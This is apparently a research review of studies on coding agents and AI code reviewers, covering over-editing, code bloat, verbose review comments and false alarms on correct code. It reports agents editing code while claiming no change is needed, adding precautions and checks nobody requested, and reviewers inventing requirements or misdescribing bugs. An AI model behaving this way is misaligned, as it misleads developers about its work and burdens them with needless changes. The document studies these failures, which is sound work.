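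- **Size.** In large open-source projects such as Elasticsearch and Spring Boot, edits were smaller relative to the project, but single turns still changed thousands of lines.

The effort result is consistent with other studies in this section. The expert result is weaker evidence of a fault than Jiang and colleagues suggest, because an agent given ten specific directions should make more edits.

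### Sycophancy or following instructions?

The agent refactored the code when the developer asked it to. Jiang and colleagues call this over-compliance and treat it as a form of sycophancy, but it also looks much like following instructions. A user who repeats a request provides relevant information, unlike an author who repeats "that's fine" about a bug, because the repetition shows that the user wants more changes, which they are entitled to.

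Making unneeded edits is sycophantic only if it compromises the agent's sound judgement. An agent that made the edits but warned that they would bring little benefit would be both obedient and honest. S3 counts that reply as a failure because it claims the code is fine and also edits it. S2 is better evidence of giving in, because when an agent declines to edit and then resumes after one more vague request, the code has not changed in between.

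A more serious problem with S3 is that it counts turns as contradictions by the agent when its own keyword search may have misread them. The search covers the agent's reply and reasoning, and decides whether the agent has claimed that no change is needed. Jiang and colleagues report a precision of 0.72 for the search, measured against the turns without edits. It flagged 430 of those 454 turns, so it must have flagged about 430 / 0.72 ≈ 597 turns in all, about 167 of them with edits. The reported accuracy of 0.936 confirms this, since 167 wrong flags and 24 missed turns leave 2,809 of 3,000 correct. The precision figure counts those 167 turns as errors by the search, while S3 counts them as contradictions, so S3 pooled over all models is 1 − 0.72, or 28%.

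Some of the 167 are probably real contradictions. Others may be replies like "I renamed one variable, and no further refactoring is needed", which is consistent. An earlier version of the search had a precision of 0.34, which would have put S3 at about 66%, and the researchers raised the precision by removing phrases that were too generic. In the study's most striking result, Opus edited in 71.7% of the turns on student projects in which it claimed to be done. That figure deserves little weight until people read the flagged turns to determine how often agents contradict themselves.

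A different experiment gets closer to the cause. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified after applying the correct fix. Nobody pressed the agents, and the right response was to leave the code alone. The five models still changed it in 35–65% of cases, not counting edits to tests and documentation. The wording of the task mattered a great deal:

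| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Under the last two instructions, Sonnet detected about equally often that somebody had already fixed the bug (79.5% and 81.0%), but only one of them made "no change" an acceptable result. More reasoning effort had no significant effect. So these agents often detect that the code is fine and edit it anyway, apparently because they interpret the task as "produce a patch". Gloaguen and colleagues call this task-level sycophancy, but a clearer task fixes much of it, which suggests that a large part of the problem is a misreading of the instruction.

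### Needless edits in bug fixes

People can argue about which edits a refactoring needed, but the smallest repair for a planted bug is known. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions. In one example, correcting a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks, type conversion and code to resample a curve. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version pass the same five tests.

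One study measured excess editing as the share of a function's tokens that a model changed, minus the share that the smallest repair changes. If a function has 100 tokens and the smallest repair changes two, a repair that changes 20 has an excess of 0.18. Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess was 0.195. GPT-5.5 at high effort reached 0.299, more than four times the figure for Claude Opus 4.7. Neither extra reasoning nor larger models reliably reduced the excess.

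Of the 530 most oversized repairs from five leading models, 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63.2% rewrote how the function processed its data. More worryingly, 34.7% changed outputs or side effects that other code may depend on. GPT-5.5 assigned these labels, but humans who checked 100 heavily edited repairs found needless edits in 82.3% of the cases they could decide, which broadly supports the labelling.

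*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), another test with planted bugs, measures edit precision, which is roughly the share of edited lines that were needed for the repair. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of tasks with an edit precision of 39.7%, despite an instruction to edit as little as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as many (75.7%) with a precision of 71.8%. Newer models do better but still edit too much. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) found in *PreciseCoder* that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 86.1% of held-out tasks from the same benchmark with a precision of 61.5%.

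*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) covers 6,728 successful patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real projects. These are harder to rewrite wholesale than short functions with planted bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 0.86 lines for every line in the developer's own patch, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 0.84. By length alone, recent models don't over-edit, but the patches still contained needless code. Of the 3,753 pieces the study flagged, 43% were in functions the developer hadn't touched, and the rest added behaviour nobody had requested or checks that could never trigger. Agents also kept editing 3,035 of 4,860 patches (62%) after the tests first passed, although some of those edits may have been useful tidying.

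Extra checks are usually harmless, but *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a case where one introduced a bug. A program that decodes messages from a device needed one check that enough data remained before it read a status value. The model added six checks. One of them could make the program leave the device's timestamp unread without moving past it, and then read part of the timestamp as the status. All the tests passed because none covered a message cut off at that point.

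### Is model code longer than human code?

Whether models write more unnecessary code than humans depends on the measure. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that functions written by models have roughly half the lines and half the complexity of human ones. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that AI-written files contain more comments, but human-written files contain more duplicated code, mainly copied between files. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), however, found that agents' pull requests were more redundant than human ones, with an average redundancy score of 0.29 against 0.15, and that human developers removed more lines.

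How large an agent's patches seem also depends on the human patches they are compared with. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), an agent's accepted patches were larger than the human ones on a benchmark without implementation hints and about the same size on one that supplied function signatures. They were smaller on a third benchmark, perhaps because comments and documentation made up a third of the human patches there.

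These findings can all be true at once, since a program can have short functions and too many of them. The evidence of bloat is strongest when an agent keeps building on its own code, which none of these findings cover. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems that grow in three to eight steps. At each step, the agent gets a new requirement and has to extend the code it wrote before. The paper measured "verbosity", the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, and "erosion", the share of the program's complexity in functions that are already too complex.

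A function's weight is its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function of complexity 16 and 100 lines, and ten functions of complexity 4 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 16 × 10 = 160, and the small ones weigh 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 200 together. Only the large function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 160 / 360, or 44%.

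| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| 473 open-source Python projects | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Agents, all steps | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the agents' runs and erosion in 77%. The increase in verbosity came almost entirely from duplicated code, while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed. In one program, Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240, with a nearly identical block for each of seven command-line options.

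The gap with human code is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers based the 137 patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the patterns may miss wasteful habits more typical of people. But the polish of well-known projects doesn't explain the gap, since the 114 hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars scored about the same as the rest (0.21 for verbosity and 0.33 for erosion). The growth within each run is also hard to dismiss.

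Agents told to refactor split code into ever more methods, while agents told to add features put everything in a few large ones. Perhaps agents respond to each request in the most direct way, and nobody has asked them to keep the program small. Asking them to do so helps only partly. A prompt that listed wasteful patterns to avoid cut GPT-5.5's verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which all tests passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models tested, such prompts mostly lowered the initial verbosity and did little to slow its growth.

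### Training models to make smaller edits

Zhan and colleagues trained three Qwen models with a reward only for passing tests, which does not discourage long patches. Edit precision fell in all three, from 49.8% to 43.2% in the largest. The number of edited lines on the held-out tasks rose only in the largest, so the training made edits less well targeted more than it made them longer. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) likewise reports that over-editing worsened during training that rewarded only correct repairs.

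Zhan and colleagues then added a reward for necessary edits. The largest model's precision rose to 79.2%, and it passed 79.3% of tasks, compared with 76.3% with the test reward alone. They argue that penalising size directly reduces correctness, as it did in the two smaller models.

Zhu and colleagues got a better result by penalizing excess edits. A repair that failed the tests scored −0.2, and one that passed scored 0.1 minus its excess edit distance, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a broken one. On kinds of bugs not used in training, their 4-billion-parameter model passed 78.2% of tasks with an average excess of 0.050, compared with 73.5% and 0.189 when trained on correctness alone. Both teams trained on bugs with small repairs, so their models might do too little when a task needs a larger change, but the results on harder bugs are fairly reassuring. The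 models that Zhan and colleagues trained only on single-line bugs also resolved more issues on SWE-bench Verified, without making larger patches. On real Java bugs, the models of Zhu and colleagues made smaller edits after training and passed about as often as before, though they repaired fewer than 15% of the bugs in both cases.

### Saying when to stop

Developers who can't retrain their agent can still tell it where the work ends. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 pairs of programming tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one fact that makes some precaution unnecessary, such as a stated limit on how many times to repeat a check. Agents went beyond the limit in 26.4% of runs when the instruction stated it, and did that much extra work in 78.5% of runs when it didn't. The difference shows that agents respond strongly to a stated limit, though the 78.5%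 isn't an error rate, because nothing in those runs ruled out the extra work.

The models responded much less to facts they had to find for themselves. Evidence that someone else was responsible for a check, such as an automated system already running the tests, lowered the rate of extra work only from 21.8% to 20.9%. Most of these facts were in the project's files and not in the instruction, so a limit on extra work probably works best in the request itself.

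Across all four types of precaution, the share of runs with unnecessary work ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 21.0%. Twenty developers rated runs that had all completed the task. They gave runs with unnecessary precautions an average of 2.58 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the other runs. They would have accepted 38% of the runs with unnecessary precautions without changes, compared with 78% of the others.

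For a bug fix, the simplest instruction is to keep as much of the original code as possible. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, adding this to the prompt cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points. For refactoring, a developer could combine a limit with permission to do nothing: "Make one pass. Name the problem that each edit solves. If you find none, leave the code unchanged and say so." Nobody has yet tested this prompt with ten repeated requests.

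Telling agents that they may leave code unchanged can make them miss more of the fixes that are needed. Gloaguen and colleagues also gave agents bugs with a faulty or incomplete fix already in place. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of cases, and permission to abstain raised this to 81.3%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. An agent should have to show that the bug is gone, ideally with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

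### Checking what an edit achieved

Jiang and colleagues propose automatic checks for edits that slip through, though they haven't tested them. One check runs the old and new versions of the program on the same inputs and compares the outputs. If a refactoring changes an output, it has either broken something or done more than refactor. Identical outputs suggest that the edit is safe, but they don't show that it was worth making, because good and pointless refactorings both leave behaviour unchanged.

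That requires a second check, for quality. A tool can measure complexity, duplication and coupling before and after each turn, and hold back an edit that improves none of them. In the refactoring study, this check would probably have let most first-turn edits through and stopped many of the later ones.

Such a rule shouldn't reject edits automatically. A clearer variable name improves none of these measures, and splitting a readable function in two can lower its complexity score while making the code harder to follow. Requiring the agent to give a reason would be safer. If it changes 120 lines and coupling rises while complexity stays flat, it should have to name the problem it solved before anyone reviews the diff.

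## Review comments that are long, numerous or general

Unneeded code gives reviewers more to read, and unneeded review comments do the same to authors. A model can write comments that are too long, post too many of them, or make them so general that the author can't act on them. These invented examples show the difference:

| Problem | What the model posts | A more useful version |
|---|---|---|
| Too long | "This function takes a thoughtful approach to retrieving user records. One aspect that may merit consideration is that, in scenarios where no matching record exists, the returned value could potentially be null, which might in turn lead to an exception on line 42." | "`find_user` returns null for an unknown ID, so line 42 crashes." |
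| Too many | Nine comments, eight about names and blank lines and one, the sixth, about a refund that the code pays twice | One comment about the double refund |
| Too general | "Consider adding more robust error handling." | "If the upload times out, line 18 leaves the temporary file on disk. Delete it in a `finally` block." |

Each problem needs its own remedy. A word limit would shorten the comment about the missing user but would not improve the advice on error handling, which is only six words. A cap of three comments per review would hide the one about the double refund unless the tool ranked it in the top three. Some long comments are justified, because a bug that depends on the order of events in several files may take a paragraph to explain.

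### ChatGPT's comments beside human ones

In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) compared human and model comments on the same code. They collected 739 human comments on 240 merged pull requests from 40 Java and Python projects and discarded 292 that recommended no improvement, such as "thanks!". That left 447 comments on 179 pull requests.

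They then asked ChatGPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, to review each file that had received one of those comments. They gave it the original file and the diff, and told it to list any issues, answer "none" if the change was fine, be brief and not describe the change. ChatGPT still wrote 1,290 comments, about 7.2 per pull request, compared with 2.5 from the human reviewers.

To compare the two sets, one researcher read each human comment next to ChatGPT's review and labeled it a match, a partial match or a miss. A match meant that ChatGPT had recommended the same improvement. A partial match meant that it had noticed the same type of problem in the same place but proposed a different solution or was vague. A second researcher checked every label, and the two settled their disagreements (22% of cases) by discussion. ChatGPT matched 45 of the 447 human comments (10%) and partially matched another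 58 (13%).

That left 1,189 ChatGPT comments that matched nothing a human had written. To find out how many of these were useful, the researchers read a sample of 292 and felt able to judge 269:

| Judgement | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 | 43% |
| Not meaningful | 68 | 25% |
| Generic | 86 | 32% |

Of the generic comments, 44 asked whether the author should change something else too, 34 asked the author to double-check the change, and 8 only summarised it.

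One of the meaningful comments identified a bug that the human reviewers had missed in Certbot, a program that manages websites' security certificates. The code was supposed to shorten two lists of domain names, but it overwrote the first list with the shortened second one. One of the comments judged not meaningful warned that two new log messages would duplicate each other, although the code could print only one of them at a time.

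The 43% probably overstates ChatGPT's performance a little, because the judges were researchers rather than developers of those projects, and "meaningful" only meant that a developer should consider the comment. The 10% understates it, because ChatGPT saw one file at a time and even two competent humans reviewing the same change wouldn't raise all the same points. Current models find far more of the known bugs than models of that generation did, so neither percentage describes a reviewer that a team would use today.

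### A limit of 50 words

The telecoms company Ericsson tried a stricter limit. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) describe a review tool built on open models of the Llama 2 generation. For one survey, they told the model to review ten Java methods "in less than 50 words" each, to include only things to improve and to write no code. Eight experienced developers commented on the results. Six comments were positive, eight neutral and ten negative. The complaints included wrong variable types, irrelevant remarks and, despite the limit, reviews that were too verbose.

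The models may have exceeded the limit, but a 50-word review can also feel wordy if 30 of the words explain a method to the person who wrote it. Ericsson's second trial supports the second explanation. Nine developers used the tool at work for fifteen days, and the researchers asked them what unsatisfactory reviews lacked. Four said the reviews sometimes just explained the code, three said they focused on irrelevant areas, and two said they were factually wrong. Four of the nine thought the tool saved them time.

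Forbidding useless content may therefore help more than limiting words. Crupi and colleagues' prompt told ChatGPT not to describe the change, and only 8 of the 269 comments they judged were mere summaries. Another 78 were generic in other ways, which the prompt had not forbidden. Neither team compared the same model with and without its instruction, so this explanation is a guess. A stricter prompt could require every comment to name the line, what goes wrong there and the input that triggers it.

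### Which comments lead to a change

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied what code authors did after reading comments from AI review tools on GitHub, most of which used GPT-4o or earlier OpenAI models. They compared 4,486 comments by four tools with 1,166 comments by people on the same projects. One model labelled whether each comment made a specific suggestion, and another checked whether later edits had at least partly carried it out.

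| Reviewer | Comments on | No suggestion | Only general suggestions | Led to a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | Whole files | 15.7% | 24.8% | 4.2% |
| code-review-gpt | Whole files | 1.6% | 18.1% | 0.9% |
| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | Blocks of lines | 15.4% | 7.4% | 19.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | Blocks of lines | 3.6% | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| People | Lines | 15.9% | 3.7% | 60.0% |

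People wrote many comments without a suggestion, including some praise, but few vague ones. The two tools that commented on whole files were vague most often and had the least effect. But the last tool in the table wrote the most specific comments of all, and authors acted on only 6.5% of them. A comment has to be correct and worth the author's effort as well as specific.

Among comments that contained a specific suggestion, concise ones were more likely to lead to a change, as were those with a code snippet and those from reviews a developer had requested manually. This doesn't show that shortening a comment makes developers more likely to act on it, because short comments tend to concern problems that are easier to fix. A typo can be pointed out in a few words and fixed in seconds, whereas a design flaw needs a longer explanation and perhaps a week of work.

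*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer and much larger dataset of 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. It measures how often code authors adopted suggestions that included replacement code.

| Type of suggestion | People | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Improve working code | 59.2% | 16.8% |
| Fix a defect | 53.7% | 16.7% |
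| Add or change tests | – | 7.6% |
| All suggestions | 56.5% | 16.6% |

One might expect authors to ignore an AI reviewer's ideas about style and act on its bug reports, but they adopted both equally rarely.

AI reviewers made 88,011 of these suggestions and people made 25,673, but authors adopted about 14,500 from each group. For each AI suggestion they adopted, authors passed over five others, compared with fewer than one for each human suggestion they adopted.

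AI comments were also harder to read, scoring about 43 on a 100-point readability scale where higher is easier, compared with 67 to 73 for human comments. The scale is based on word and sentence length, so it doesn't show whether the comments were longer. Technical names may also lower the score.

### What an adoption rate leaves out

The share of comments that lead to a change is a poor measure of their value, because some good comments don't call for a change. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, 31% of people's comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it. A reviewer who asks why the author removed something, for example, may need only a good answer.

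A change can also be trivial or make the code worse. Counting changes gives ten corrected typos ten times the weight of one prevented outage. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions did, although some of that growth may have come from necessary checks.

Authority is probably part of the reason authors adopt suggestions from human reviewers more often than from tools. An author often needs a human reviewer's approval to merge, so ignoring that person's comments is risky, while ignoring a bot's usually has no consequences.

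Adoption rates also depend on how adoption is counted. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the author changed the exact line within the same pull request, made it more like the suggested code and then merged it. They did not count a bug fix made in another file or a later pull request. Lin and colleagues found a higher acceptance rate for CodeRabbit (36.4%), but they included only comments that they could pair with a developer's response. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 85–87% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment.

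### The cost in review time

Long or numerous review comments give developers more to read and check. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers check whether the AI comments on pull requests they review are valid.

The largest study of the time teams spend on review examined coding agents rather than AI review comments. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used activity records from about 700 firms to compare changes at firms that had adopted AI tools with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them. In the August version of the paper, coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, but the number of completed tasks didn't rise significantly. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision.

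In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) reports figures from the paper's November update, which covers 655 firms. Pull requests rose by 35.7%, the time from submission to approval by 56.1% and comments per change by 38.6%.

At least three things could have contributed to that 56.1%, so long-winded AI reviews may not be the only cause. More pull requests make a longer queue, even if every review stays the same. Code that is worse or harder to follow needs more discussion. Longer comments take longer to read, but the study counted comments, not words, and people still wrote most of the comments.

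He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) separate the first two causes in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the increase in code roughly doubled the number of pull requests each reviewer had to handle.

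The study compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't appear to come from repairing bad code. Developers may use AI for different kinds of work, so the comparison doesn't show that AI caused these differences.

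The 9% refers only to human comments. Review bots wrote about half of all comments at this company, and He and colleagues didn't estimate how long people spent reading those. The evidence therefore shows that more code adds a large burden and each AI-authored change adds a smaller one, but it can't show how much wordy comments add. A company could measure that by randomly giving some authors a short version of each finding and others a long one, then comparing how long they take and how many bugs they fix.

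The two studies also found different responses to the load. Reviewers commented more at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. At the company with the target, the share of pull requests with a written human review fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an AI review rose from 19% to 84%. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the measure would miss a slow one. An overloaded team can apparently slow down or read less, and pressure to meet a target for merged changes pushes it towards reading less.

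Pull request descriptions have also become longer. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, studied 669 developers and found that their descriptions grew by 76.8% after they adopted agents. Reviews became faster and less detailed over the same period, but the same happened in projects without agents, so Awan doesn't attribute this change to agents. Some of the added description may be useful, such as an account of the tests, but reviewers still have to read it to find out.

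An older result suggests that models speed up review. Collante, Abedu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process*, found that pull requests took a median of 9 hours to resolve when developers had used GPT for help and 23 hours otherwise. The data are from May 2024, and developers chose when to ask for help, so they may have used GPT on simpler changes. They also asked for this help, which is quite different from receiving seven comments that nobody requested.

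### What a filter loses

Hiding the comments that a review tool rates least valuable usually raises precision and lowers recall. Suppose a month's changes contain 40 real defects and the tool posts 200 comments. Thirty comments each report a different real defect, and the other 170 are wrong, trivial or general. The tool also gives each comment a confidence score, so the team can hide those below a chosen level.

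| | Comments shown | Real defects reported | Precision | Recall | Reading time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 30 | 15% | 75% | 10 hours |
| Mild filter | 60 | 24 | 40% | 60% | 3 hours |
| Strict filter | 20 | 15 | 75% | 37.5% | 1 hour |

The mild filter saves seven hours and hides six real defects, so the team saves 70 minutes for each hidden defect. Switching to the strict filter saves only two more hours and hides nine more defects, or about 13 minutes for each additional one. Plenty of bugs take more than 70 minutes to deal with after release, so on these figures many teams should use no filter.

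That conclusion assumes that people read the last comment as carefully as the first. Suppose they give up after five hours. If the comments are in random order, they will have read 100 of them and found about 15 defects. With the mild filter, they would have found 24 in three hours. A filter that lowers the tool's recall can therefore raise the number of defects the team fixes. The benefit depends on how many comments people would otherwise skip.

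In the data from Sun and colleagues, about 15% of the comments from two of the tools contained no suggestion, and hiding those loses no defects. Deleting every vague comment, however, would discard some real findings, because ChatGPT comments that partially matched a human comment sometimes identified the right problem but described it vaguely. The tool could instead send a vague comment back to the model and ask for the line and the input that causes the failure, then drop the comment if the model can't supply them.

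There is little direct evidence on how well such filters work. Crupi and colleagues unintentionally produced a similar effect when they gave ChatGPT more context, including the pull request's description, all the changed files and the files those imported. They could fit 155 of the 179 pull requests into the new prompt. ChatGPT then approved 56% of them without comment, up from 4%, and its unmatched comments fell from 1,189 to 384.

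But the remaining comments were worse. The share that were meaningful fell from 43% to 31%, and the share that were not meaningful rose from 25% to 48%. Matches with human comments fell from 10% to 4%. If the sample's shares hold for all the unmatched comments, the number of meaningful ones fell from roughly 2.6 per pull request to 0.7. A team that judged the new prompt only by the number of comments would have counted it as an improvement.

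Letting developers decide when to request a review is another kind of filter. In the data from Sun and colleagues, comments from requested reviews led to changes more often, but the developers may have requested reviews when they had time to act on them. A reviewer that runs only on request will also miss bugs when developers feel confident in their changes and don't ask for a review.

A team that filters comments should keep the hidden ones and have someone read a random sample, say 50 a month. If three of the 50 report real defects and the tool hid 1,000 comments, it hid about 60 real findings, though an estimate from so small a sample is very uncertain. An LLM judge could read more of the hidden comments. LLM judges favor longer answers less than they used to, but the team can test its own judge by adding empty sentences to a few comments and seeing whether their scores rise.

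## Faults reported in correct code

A model may write a short, specific review comment that reports a crash that can't happen or a violation of a rule that doesn't exist, and then offer a fix. Researchers use the term "over-correction" for this tendency to judge correct code defective. Someone has to spend time finding out that the report is false, and a developer or coding agent that believes it will change working code.

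Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen measured over-correction in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. They showed models a written requirement and a short Python function, and asked whether the function met the requirement. The models couldn't run the code. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two public collections of small programming exercises, and QuixBugs, a public collection of classic algorithms with known bugs. Each of the roughly 700 tasks had a correct and a buggy version, so the study measured both false alarms and missed defects.

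### Three prompts for the same question

The first prompt asked only for "yes" or "no", and the second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for the verdict and, if it was "no", an explanation of the problem followed by a fix for the code.

In the paper, "this code is correct" is the positive answer, so a "false negative" is a false alarm and a "false positive" is a missed defect. The table gives the results in these plainer terms for MBPP, which supplied most of the tasks.

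| Model | False alarms: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Missed defects: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 3.7% | 0% | about 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 10.3% | 11.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
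| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% | 5.3% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

On HumanEval, the first three models rejected about 26% of the correct functions when asked only for a verdict. The models missed defects most often on QuixBugs, where Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy functions under the same prompt.

The prompt that asked for a fix produced more false alarms than the verdict-only prompt for every model on every benchmark. Asking for an explanation without a fix roughly doubled GPT-4o's false alarms on MBPP but lowered Mistral's on all three benchmarks. When GPT-4o was asked for a fix instead of only a verdict, its false alarms on MBPP rose from 184 to 451, while its missed defects fell from 19 to about zero. That is roughly 14 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught, in a test set where half the code was buggy.

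The longer prompt could have made the models worse at judging code or only quicker to object, and the discrimination measure d′ helps separate these effects. Calculated from the published MBPP rates, d′ is about 1.7 for Gemini and 1.3 for Claude under both the first and third prompts, so the request for a fix mostly made these two models stricter. For the small open models, d′ fell slightly, from 1.1 to 0.9 for Llama and from 1.3 to 1.1 for Mistral. GPT-4o missed too few defects for a reliable estimate.

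### Why asking for a fix changes the verdict

Jin and Chen propose that a model that has to justify its answer and patch the code starts to assume that there is a defect. The model gives its verdict before it writes the explanation or the fix, so writing them can't have caused it to answer "no". The prompt probably did, since it gave instructions only for what to do after a "no". Jin and Chen acknowledge that a prompt can imply a stricter standard in this way.

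Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested two prompts that asked for analysis before a verdict and did not ask for a fix. The first had the model list what the requirement demanded and check the code against each item. The second had it describe what the program should do, describe what the code did, and compare the two descriptions. The second prompt cut GPT-4o's false alarm rate on HumanEval from 47.6% to 14.6%. Each prompt reduced false alarms in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, but the first raised GPT-4o's rate on MBPP from 36.3% to 51.7%.

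That experiment used only correct code, so a prompt that made the models approve everything would have scored perfectly. It can't show how many bugs the new prompts would let through.

The two papers also report different false-alarm rates for the same model. On HumanEval with a verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o's rate was 47.6% in the earlier paper and 26.2% in the later one. These rates depend on both the model and the prompt, and a small change in either can alter them substantially.

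### What the models claimed was wrong

For the later paper, Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code by the main reason given. Four reasons covered 87% of the explanations. The examples in this table are invented.

| Claimed problem | Share | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | "The loop skips the last item" |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | "The result must be sorted" |
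| Boundary error | 13.2% | "This should be `<=`, not `<`" |
| Misread requirement | 11.7% | "It should return the position", when the task asks for the value |

The rest included imagined crashes, unlikely inputs and vague objections. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a model to ignore style would have removed few of these false alarms.

An invented requirement can sound quite reasonable. Suppose the task is "Return the words in a sentence that have more than n letters", and the code is

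`return [w for w in sentence.split() if len(w) > n]`

The model answers "no", on the grounds that the result should not contain duplicates, and offers a version that removes repeated words. For "the dog saw the cat" and n = 2, the original returns five words and the new version returns four. The task doesn't mention duplicates, so the original is correct and the new version adds a bug.

Some of these objections would be reasonable if phrased as questions. MBPP describes many of its tasks in a single sentence, and a careful human reviewer might also ask whether repeated words should appear twice. The paper acknowledges that a reference solution may follow only one of several valid readings of a task. This may partly explain why Claude rejected 58.5% of the correct functions on MBPP but only 26.2% on HumanEval.

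Models also misdescribe faulty code. In one of the paper's examples, a function that counts the digits of a number should loop until the number is 0, but the buggy version loops until it is 12. The model rightly rejected the code, but said that the digit-counting logic was missing, when only the value in the loop condition was wrong. It also said that the loop stops too early for 11223305. If the function drops one digit per round, as digit counters usually do, that number never becomes 12 and the loop never ends. A developer who trusted the model's comment would look for the wrong bug.

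When models correctly rejected buggy code, their explanations named the right type of bug in only 38–75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The explanations described the right symptom at least 91% of the time, but the symptoms were as broad as "incorrect output". GPT-4o graded the explanations, so these figures are approximate.

The models' explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts. This happened 61 times with GPT-4o, and in 93% of those cases it rejected code that its explanation described as fine. In most of Gemini's 147 contradictions, it approved the code and then listed defects. A review tool could check for such mismatches before posting a comment.

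### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen's remedy uses the model's own repair as evidence. When a model rejects a function and supplies a fix, a program runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. What happens next depends on the results:

| Original code | Proposed fix | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Drop the complaint, because the fix changes nothing |
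| Passes | Fails | Drop the complaint, because the fix breaks the code |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the complaint |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and let the model judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view; keep the complaint if this settles nothing |

In the example about long words, a test with a repeated word would pass on the original code and fail on the repaired version, so the tool would discard the reported fault.

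In a separate run, the filter cut the average false alarm rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The rate of missed defects rose by an average of 2 percentage points on QuixBugs and by less on HumanEval and MBPP.

These results probably overstate how well the filter works, because it had access to the benchmark's tests, which the correct functions should pass by design. Anyone with those tests could run them on the submitted code and learn most of the answer without asking a model. The paper began with the harder case of a review with no ready-made tests, but the experiment doesn't show how the filter would do with only the tests that GPT-4o wrote.

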